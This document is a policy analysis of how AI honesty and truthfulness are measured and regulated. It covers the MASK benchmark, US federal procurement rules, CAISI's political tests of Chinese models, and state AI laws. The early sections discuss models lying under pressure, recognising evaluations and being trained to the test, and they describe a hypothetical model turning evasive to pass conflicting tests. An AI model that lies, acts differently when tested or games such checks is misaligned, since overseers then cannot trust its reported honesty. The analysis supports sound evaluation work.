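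It is also unclear what counts as a lie. MASK aims to use situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but it doesn't check intent reply by reply. SpaceXAI's correction for role-play addresses a real ambiguity, since a model that writes a villain's speech is not trying to fool its user. A statement written in the role of a press officer is harder to classify, because the public may still believe it. In a legal test, whoever decided which role-play counts as lying could change a company's score without any change in its model.

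The MASK benchmark counts only explicit falsehoods as lies. A chatbot that mentions a used car's new tyres but omits that the car was in a crash would not be counted as lying. Consumer law often treats misleading omissions as deceptive, so a perfect score would not show that a chatbot complies with that law.

Errors by the judge matter more as scores approach 100%. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that a second model agreed with the judge on 89.5% of 210 replies to MASK questions. In 11 cases, the two assigned opposite positions to the same reply. According to the paper, a few percent of any lie rate is noise from the judge. SpaceXAI may have a better judge, but Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

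The three benchmarks are in English, while the EU has 24 official languages. The research on political questions to Chinese models found that a model's behaviour can vary between languages. Translating the benchmarks wouldn't fully solve this, because a misconception that is common in the United States may be unknown in Estonia. A pressure prompt about US politics may also put little pressure on a model answering in Greek.

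A legal pass mark would give developers a strong reason to train for the test, and MASK scores can change substantially even without retraining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it was answering. The gains were largest on known facts and on facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller on invented statistics, a difference that a single score would not show.

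Damage to a model can lower its lie rate without making it more honest. In the study with the 210 replies, one version of the QwQ model seemed to lie less after training, but 32% of its reasoning under pressure never finished, and about 10% of its replies answered a question the model had made up.

Models may also recognise the test. MASK's prompts avoid names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" because they make a prompt look artificial, but the public examples have been available since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and advises readers to also consider its findings on evaluation awareness.

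### The case for using the tests anyway

Defenders of honesty benchmarks can reply that having no separate measure of honesty is worse, because companies then tend to present accuracy as honesty. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic defined its honesty tests as checks on whether models provide accurate and factual information. By that definition, a model becomes more honest whenever it learns more facts, even if it lies as often as before.

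Supporters of honesty benchmarks also argue that the tests are useful even if models don't have beliefs. Larger models passed MASK's consistency checks more often, which suggests that the test measures something stable. Courts already infer people's intentions from their words and actions, because intentions cannot be observed directly. Similarly, a company's chatbot that gives the correct safety record to a neutral questioner and a false one to a buyer has behaved suspiciously, whether or not it has beliefs.

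Honesty tests also have a political advantage over the truthfulness standard. MASK detects a lie by comparing two of the model's own positions, and uses the correct answer only to calculate accuracy. A regulator could therefore enforce an honesty rule without deciding which position is true. This would reduce the danger of an official arbiter of truth that worried Evans and colleagues. Some danger would remain, because someone still has to choose the topics and decide what counts as role-play.

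Training for the test is less of a problem if it makes the model more honest in general. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a method that uses no MASK data and trains a model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain request. If a model trained this way scored higher on questions it had never seen, that would be fairly good evidence that it had become more honest. Scale AI keeps 500 MASK examples private, so evaluators can compare a model's results on the private and public examples.

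These replies support using the tests as evidence more than setting a pass mark. A regulator could require developers to report honest answers, evasions and lies separately, along with accuracy, and investigate when the figures worsen. Llama 3.2 1B would then no longer look especially honest, because the report would show that 73% of its results were evasions or missing beliefs. Evans and colleagues expected minimum standards to start low and rise as the technology improved.

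Authorities could also run the test themselves. Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests hosted by the UK government, includes a version of *MASK* that lets the user choose how many times to repeat each prompt. It counts the model as lying on a prompt if any attempt contains a lie. Using ten attempts raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate from 26.6% to 42.1%. A rule that named MASK but not the number of attempts would let developers report the lower figure.

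## Truthful output as a condition in US federal policy

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14319, the US government has had a policy since 2025 of buying only truthful language models. The White House budget office and the main federal purchasing agency have since turned this condition into disclosure requests and contract terms. No regulator is known to require a score on an honesty benchmark. Neither the order nor the budget office's memorandum names a benchmark or a pass mark, so officials must decide what evidence is enough.

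### The two principles

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, says agencies may buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example.

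In benchmark terms, truth-seeking mostly means accuracy, plus a duty to admit uncertainty. It doesn't cover honesty as MASK tests it.

Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also lets vendors meet this requirement through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A vendor that secretly instructed its model to favour one party's energy policy would breach the principle, but one that disclosed the same instruction could argue that it complied.

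The order justifies this by the government's role as a customer. It says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Its main example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in generated images. This is an odd example for an order about language models, though the budget office later told agencies to apply its guidance to image tools as well, where practicable.

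### What M-26-04 asks vendors to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the principles, but took three weeks longer. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum covers every language model that an agency buys, including one built into other software. It exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, although agencies should still check the open-source models before using them.

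An agency must request four things from every vendor:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often includes benchmark scores
- resources that help users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Most large developers already publish the first three. If an agency wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, it may ask how the vendor trained the model to be factual, what the model's filters block and what the system prompt instructs the model to do when sources conflict. The agency may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and for benchmark scores on "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy".

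That list includes honesty and accuracy separately, but the memorandum defines neither. A vendor could offer a MASK score for honesty and a SimpleQA score for accuracy, or use a single accuracy test for both. M-26-04 sets no minimum score, and vendors choose and run their own tests. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* says the memorandum directs vendors to measure and disclose political bias, but agencies need not ask for those results.

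OMB set no score because the executive order told it to avoid "over-prescription" and to let vendors comply in different ways. Under the resulting policy, agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend a contract. Hickok (2026) criticises the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

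The contract terms have more force than the disclosure list. New contracts must require compliance with the principles, and agencies should label the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. An agency can then end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* warns that the label could also expose vendors to the False Claims Act. Under that act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the damages, plus a penalty for each claim. Without a pass mark, vendors may find it hard to know when they are at risk.

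Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Unless OMB extends it, the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027.

### From principles to a contract clause

On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, published a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft repeated both principles almost word for word, including the reference to DEI. It would also have let the government test a vendor's system at any time on the government's own benchmarks, without disclosing the questions or methods. Vendors would have had to supply tools to run these tests automatically.

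A second draft followed in June. It dropped the reference to DEI but kept the unannounced tests on undisclosed benchmarks, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of this draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

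GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describe how far the agency retreated.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Commercial efforts to ensure the system is truthful | Ensure the model is truthful | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
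| Neutrality | Neutral and nonpartisan; names DEI | Neutral and nonpartisan; DEI not named | No separate duty |
| Government tests | At any time, on undisclosed benchmarks | Unannounced, on undisclosed benchmarks | Automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The final clause therefore requires less of vendors but leaves the government with broad powers to test models and stop using them. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any change that makes outputs materially more biased or less truthful. A vendor can't do this reliably unless it runs the same tests before and after each update, so the clause gives vendors a reason to measure bias, though it doesn't specify how.

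GSA also limited what a vendor pays if an agency ends the contract for cause and has to remove the model. The March draft made vendors liable for all reasonable costs when the cause was a breach of the principles. The final clause caps what a vendor owes at 25% of the value of the affected order. If an agency cancelled a $2 million order and spent $800,000 removing the chatbot, it could recover at most $500,000.

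The clause applies only where the language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA planned to include it in the 6 November update of its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

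The executive order still restricts what agencies may buy, so the neutrality duty remains in federal policy even though it was dropped from the clause. The clause also lets the government request documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although it no longer lists those principles, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, "both technically and contractually".

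### How CAISI scores Chinese models

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published its own political tests, but for Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

CAISI's first evaluation, in autumn 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the political part had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST announced that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as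 many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

The rates behind that ratio are low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed a narrative in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for the US models. If each model answered each question once, V3.1 did so about 10 times in English and 23 times in Chinese, and a US model did so four to six times. The English gap is then only about five answers, which a slightly different choice of questions could erase, but the Chinese gap is much harder to explain that way.

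CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a "CCP alignment score" of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal censorship in the other two languages. Testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI had expanded its set of questions and narratives since the DeepSeek report, so the two reports' scores are not comparable.

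The score is the average percentage of official talking points that a model's answers agree with. If a question has four talking points, an answer that agrees with one of them scores 25%. An average of 26% could mean that every answer from Kimi contained a little propaganda, or that about a quarter of its answers repeated all the talking points and the rest repeated none. A user would notice the second pattern much sooner.

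NIST labels the results as censorship, but agreeing with talking points is different from refusing to answer. If a refusal counts as agreeing with nothing, a model that declined every question about Tibet would score 0% and look uncensored. The test also does not penalize a model for repeating false claims by the US government.

### One answer, two opposite marks

China's generative AI standard lists harm to the national image as a risk, so many of the answers that would lower a model's CCP alignment score could count against the model under that standard.

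Suppose Chinese and US assessors ask ten questions on which the Chinese government's account conflicts with the historical evidence. Model A gives the official account every time. It would probably pass all ten in China and get an alignment score from CAISI close to 100%, the worst possible score. Model B contradicts the official account every time, so CAISI would score it close to 0%, but a Chinese assessor could fail all ten answers.

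Model C changes the subject. Its output contains no talking points and nothing that harms the national image, so it may do well on both tests. China's limit on refusals may not prevent this, since an assessor could count a change of subject as an answer. A developer that wants to sell one model in both countries therefore has a reason to make it evasive, though avoiding factual questions would fit poorly with the US principle of truth-seeking.

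Most questions do not cause this conflict. Both governments would presumably want a chatbot to give the correct dose of a medicine, for example. The two tests also differ in legal effect. CAISI's score informs users and agencies, while the Chinese test supports the filing that public chatbots need.

Vendors can instead build a separate version for each market. M-26-04 lets US agencies request details of any changes a vendor made to comply with rules from a government other than the US federal one. Such rules include China's content rules, the EU's AI Act and US state laws. According to MeriTalk, the final GSA clause requires vendors to disclose changes made for foreign governments.

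### Attempts to measure neutrality

A test of American political bias needs a different design, because there is no single official line to compare answers with. M-26-04 mentions only one method, which is to test pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, then for one against it, and compare their length, quality and caveats.

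Suppose a tester runs 200 such pairs, and the model declines 6 requests from one side and 26 from the other. The refusal rates are 3% and 13%, a gap of ten percentage points. A model that declined all 400 requests would have a gap of zero and look even-handed, so testers need to measure helpfulness as well as neutrality. The memorandum lists both but gives no method for combining them.

Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. A model can write equally good essays on both sides of the minimum wage debate, which is partly about values, but it cannot do the same truthfully on whether vaccines cause autism. A model that followed the truth-seeking principle on the vaccine question would look biased in the test. Whoever writes the test must therefore decide which disputes are about facts, and that decision is often political.

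*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tried to reduce the question writer's influence by basing its questions on Chinese-language news articles in eleven subject areas. The researchers turned each article into an open question, without the original names, dates and places. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and rated the answers automatically. This approach can find bias on ordinary subjects, such as technology, that a list of famous controversies would miss. But the selection of news still shapes the questions, and an automatic rater can have a political slant too.

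### May a buyer insist on the truth?

Supporters of the federal policy can point out that every buyer specifies what it wants. A tax office that rejects a chatbot for misstating the rules isn't censoring anyone, and the vendor can still sell the chatbot elsewhere. Disclosure also helps agencies with limited expertise, since an official who can read a hidden system prompt can see that it favours a party without running a statistical test. Even some critics want the government to test for bias. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that such testing is "hard to criticize".

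She objects to the clause letting the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", because she fears that officials could decide that certain content is ideological and refuse to work with a company over it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but that an administration could still interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly. Evans and colleagues had proposed several evaluation bodies to guard against such pressure, but under the GSA clause the government, as the customer, writes and marks the test and can suspend the product.

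Such pressure could affect people who never use a government chatbot, because a company that sells the same model to everyone may find it cheaper to change the model for all its customers than to maintain a federal version. Vendors can limit this effect by adjusting only the system prompt or filters for federal users, which M-26-04 allows.

Many federal suppliers cannot change the model because they build products on another company's software. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such firms generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. The final duty to make "reasonable efforts" addresses much of that complaint but is difficult to enforce. An agency would have to show that a vendor's efforts were unreasonable, and without an agreed measure it has no industry norm to compare them with.

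### From purchasing to state law

On the day OMB issued M-26-04, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. The order criticised what it called a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", according to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. It also instructed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The reasoning is that a company misleads its users if it changes a correct answer to comply with state law.

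The truthful-output condition works best for plain facts. A law that made a chatbot give a false date would fit it well, but few states are likely to pass one. Laws against discrimination by AI systems are harder to classify. For example, a hiring tool might give women lower scores because it learned from a company that had mostly promoted men, and a state might require the developer to correct this. The original scores may accurately summarize the company's records and still poorly predict who would do the job well, so calling them "truthful outputs" assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

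The government also cannot defend this instruction as a customer's choice, because it concerns products that private companies sell to each other and to the public. GovWin expects states to challenge the order in court.

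## US state laws that refer to outside standards

Several of the state AI laws that the Trump administration wants to override rely on outside standards. Texas lets a company use a voluntary federal framework as part of a defence. California requires the largest developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit from 2028. None of these laws sets a minimum safety level for models.

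### The NIST framework and its four functions

The federal text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023. NIST announced it as a guidance document "for voluntary use" by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible.
- Map: work out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
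- Measure: test for those risks and track them.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with, and act.

In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the Govern function runs through the other three. Suppose an employer applies the framework to a résumé scorer. Under Map, it lists the groups of applicants the software could disadvantage. Under Measure, it finds an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. Under Manage, it chooses whether to fix the software, drop it or keep it. Under Govern, it has already named the person who makes that choice. The framework does not determine which choice is right at 0.75, so two employers could make opposite decisions and both show that they had worked through all four functions.

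NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is meant for every sector, so a pass mark would be hard to write. Organisations can instead use profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular setting according to the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A company that tolerates more risk can therefore accept a result that a more cautious company would reject. That is sensible in a guide for managers, but it gives a court little help in deciding whether a company complied.

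### Colorado repeals its defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered firms a defence linked to following the NIST framework. The defence mattered because the act imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The act also required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which a firm could have organised around NIST's four functions.

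Firms will not be able to use that defence, because the 2024 act will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, before the original was due to start on 30 June. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that the new act removes the duty of care. A comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists no governance duties under the new law.

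The statute replacing the Colorado AI Act covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it relies on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new statute doesn't require companies to manage risk, so they have much less to gain from proving that they managed it well.

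### The Texas defence

Texas enacted its own defence in June 2025 in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback from someone else, testing, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review option requires the company to substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

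This defence protects less than the term "safe harbour" suggests. Following the profile does not protect a company that never finds its violation, and a company that finds the problem through red-teaming has a defence even if it ignores every framework. The defence also applies only in actions by the state attorney general, so it would not help if a customer sued the company for negligence under other law.

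A company can use the defence without having corrected the violation. A separate provision gives a company 60 days after the attorney general's notice to correct the problem and document the correction before the state can sue. Penalties for uncorrected violations run from $10,000 to $12,000 if a court considers them curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 if it does not.

A risk-management framework is also a poor match for the act's prohibitions, which mostly require intent. For example, a company may not deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove that intent. An internal review based on NIST's framework is good at finding an accidental impact ratio of 0.75, which is not in itself a violation in Texas, but is much less likely to uncover a manager's deliberate plan to discriminate. The act also presumes that everyone used reasonable care,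 whether or not they follow a framework, though none of its prohibitions imposes a duty of care.

The profile that Texas chose covers generative AI, but the act covers almost any AI system, including a résumé scorer that generates no text. The scorer's maker may prefer to rely on another "recognized" framework, but the act does not specify who must recognise it. Because the act refers to the most recent version of the profile, the law stays current without a new vote, but a federal agency can also change a Texas company's defence by revising a voluntary document.

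### California's clause on outside standards

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to disclose how they use standards. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

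California's law names no standard. One developer might promise in its framework to test every model by a method in a particular NIST document, and another might write that it reviews relevant standards once a year. Both have described an approach. Because California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, the first developer has made a voluntary standard binding on itself, whereas the second could hardly break its promise.

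Legislators justified the law by citing a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Yet developers set their own thresholds for dangerous model capabilities, so their reports may be hard to compare.

SB 53 lets developers follow federal rules in place of state ones for only one duty, reporting critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses a designated federal text counts as meeting the state's reporting rules to the extent that it follows that text, and any breach of the text violates California law. Because guidance documents can qualify, a developer could make voluntary federal advice binding on itself by choosing it.

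From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal rules. These are only recommendations, so the 10^26 figure stays unless the legislature amends it.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow those of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The Illinois clause on national and international standards uses the same words as California's.

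The main addition is the audit, which has no counterpart in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes a 2025 version of that bill that would have required yearly audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the enacted law does not require them.

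Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with section 10, which requires a developer to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and report on new models. The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Cooley (2026) sees a shift towards requiring companies to show that their processes are "actually operating as intended". But section 10 sets no minimum for the safeguards, so the developer decides what its processes are intended to do.

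Section 10 also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These can guide how an auditor collects evidence and reports on it, but they do not determine how well a model should resist misuse. Similarly, an accountant can confirm that a company recorded its loans correctly without judging whether it borrowed too much.

The rules on auditor independence resemble New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and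 each later one as much as $3 million.

Illinois also accepts federal rules in place of its own, but on different terms from California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that federal rules can replace the whole Illinois act, but only if they include equivalent incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits. If a federal agency required companies to report critical incidents within ten days, its deadline would be stricter than California's usual 15 days but looser than Illinois's 72 hours. California could accept the federal deadline but Illinois probably could not, so a developer active in both states would still need two procedures.

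SB 315 does not accept foreign rules, but another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as complying with one of the bill's duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same framework and thresholds but does not require developers to use an auditor, so outsiders who doubt a developer's account have to rely on the state to investigate.

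### California's voluntary verifiers

California returned to outside verification with SB 813, which went through three versions. Under the first, a private body designated by the attorney general could certify a model and so give its developer civil immunity for harms the model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). This safe harbour would have been far stronger than the one in Texas.

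By June 2026 the bill no longer included the immunity, and it proposed a state commission to write two kinds of standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, while advanced standards would have covered systems that did substantially better. Under the advanced standards, an auditor would have judged whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" to its purpose and to the people it affected. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in the EU's requirement of appropriate accuracy, but at least the commission, not the developer, would have had to define it.

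Amendments in August removed the commission and the state standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed this and noted that no company would need an audit to develop or deploy AI in California. It still considered a state scheme for verifiers premature.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework under which a state agency sets requirements, including appropriate expertise, for independent verification organisations. Newsom also signed AB 1405 that day, which according to CIO Dive creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

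California will therefore regulate the people who verify AI systems more closely than the level of safety those systems must meet. CIO Dive reports that these verifiers will assess compliance with state law. For a frontier developer, the most relevant state law is SB 53, which requires the developer to follow a safety framework it wrote itself.

### Two developers with different promises

Suppose two large developers each release a model that is good at writing software. In its framework, Developer A promises a filter for requests to attack computer systems but does not specify how well it must work. In tests, the filter stops 70% of these requests. Developer A reviews that figure, decides it is acceptable and publishes it accurately. Developer B promises a filter that stops at least 95% of these requests, then releases a model whose filter stops 90%.

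Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 would get past A's filter and 100 past B's. B has broken its promise, although A has the weaker safeguard.

| Law | Basis for judging the developer | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Its own framework and the truth of its statements | No violation | Violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably the same, given the shared template | Probably no violation | Probably a violation |
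| Illinois SB 315 | Section 10, including its own framework | Favourable audit | Audit may report a material deviation |
| California SB 813 | State law, if the developer hires a verifier | Probably favourable | Probably unfavourable |
| Texas act of 2025 | Prohibitions that mostly require intent | No violation | No violation |
| Colorado act of 2026 | Duties about automated decisions on consumers | Does not apply | Does not apply |

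The Illinois auditor could see A's 70% figure and still have no violation to report. Section 10 requires A to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release, and A carried out that review. The auditor can confirm that the review took place without agreeing with its conclusion. California could act against A if A advertised the filter as highly effective, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

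B could also leave the filter as it is and comply from then on by lowering its promise to 90% and publishing the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The public would at least see the change, and customers or journalists could ask why B had made it. In the EU, A's weak promise might not meet the Code of Practice's requirement for a state-of-the-art framework.

A different kind of review would also catch A. According to the California committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that independent evaluators publish their own view of a developer's risk report, including whether they disagree with its assessment of the level of risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as it does with aircraft. An evaluator under either proposal could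 conclude that 300 attacks are too many to let through. But someone would first have to write those standards, and in 2024 Anthropic considered it unclear what they should be.

### Arguments over safe harbours

Supporters of safe harbours, like defenders of China's fixed pass marks, value certainty. A small company can follow the NIST framework and keep records more easily than it can predict what a judge will consider reasonable care. A legal benefit also gives firms a reason to spend money on a voluntary framework they might otherwise ignore.

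The Texas act adds a third reason by protecting companies that find their own violations through testing. Without such protection, testing can create evidence for an opponent, as employers in New York City have reason to fear. Texas companies therefore have less reason to avoid testing.

Critics worry that a firm can hold the meetings, fill in the risk register and still release a harmful product. The NIST framework is especially vulnerable to this because NIST wrote it to help managers, who can adapt it to their own tolerance for risk. A court cannot easily use it to decide whether a company "substantially complies", and a company that accepted a high risk and recorded its reasons might well qualify.

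The danger grows with the legal benefit. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a person harmed by a certified model could have lost the right to sue even if the certifier had made a mistake. Developers would also have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier if several had competed for customers. The Texas defence is less dangerous because it covers only state enforcement of a narrow act.

A legislature could keep most of the benefit by limiting it to companies that show they tested for the particular harm in question, disclosed what they found and corrected the problem. This would still reward honest testing, but a company could no longer win by producing a well-organised file about a risk it had not addressed.

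### Federal efforts to override state law

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought to weaken state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override one by passing a law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. States had anticipated being overridden, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. When Governor Newsom signed it, he wrote that the state would need to align its rules with any national standards that maintained or exceeded its protections, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025).

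In a statement attached to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), the governor said it was unclear what federal law would require. If federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he said, he would instruct agencies to protect the state's federal funding.

Colorado faced the most direct federal pressure. The data-training company Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement of the 2024 act on 27 April 2026, after xAI challenged it, and that the US Department of Justice joined the case. The legislature replaced the act within three weeks. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules among the reasons. Federal pressure thus helped remove a state's AI duties without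 a final court ruling or an act of Congress.

The larger states moved the other way. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the US AI market, and Dougherty describes the result as a national standard driven by states. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. A patchwork of state laws is less of a concern for developers if the three states' laws are similar.

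In mid-2026 LawFuel wrote that it was unclear whether even Colorado's narrower replacement would survive a federal challenge. California still enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 that September, and McNerney defended his bill by saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. States were evidently still legislating on the assumption that their laws would stand. If Congress passes a national standard, SB 53 will not apply where the federal law overrides it, however weak the federal requirements are. Illinois's equivalence test would not protect SB 315 either, because it only determines which federal rules the state chooses to accept.

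## ISO/IEC 42001 and recognition across borders

The Texas and California laws refer to international frameworks or standards without naming one. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an obvious candidate. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The EU asked for a separate standard for its AI Act, so a certified firm that sells there still has other requirements to meet.

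### What the standard requires

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes that an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a firm that already follows those can add AI to its existing procedures. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, so both the maker of a résumé scorer and an employer that buys it could seek a certificate.

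The maker would first decide which parts of its business the management system covers. Its top managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff would then assess the risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how the scorer could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, and the maker must justify leaving any out. It would then keep records, audit itself, review the results and correct failures.

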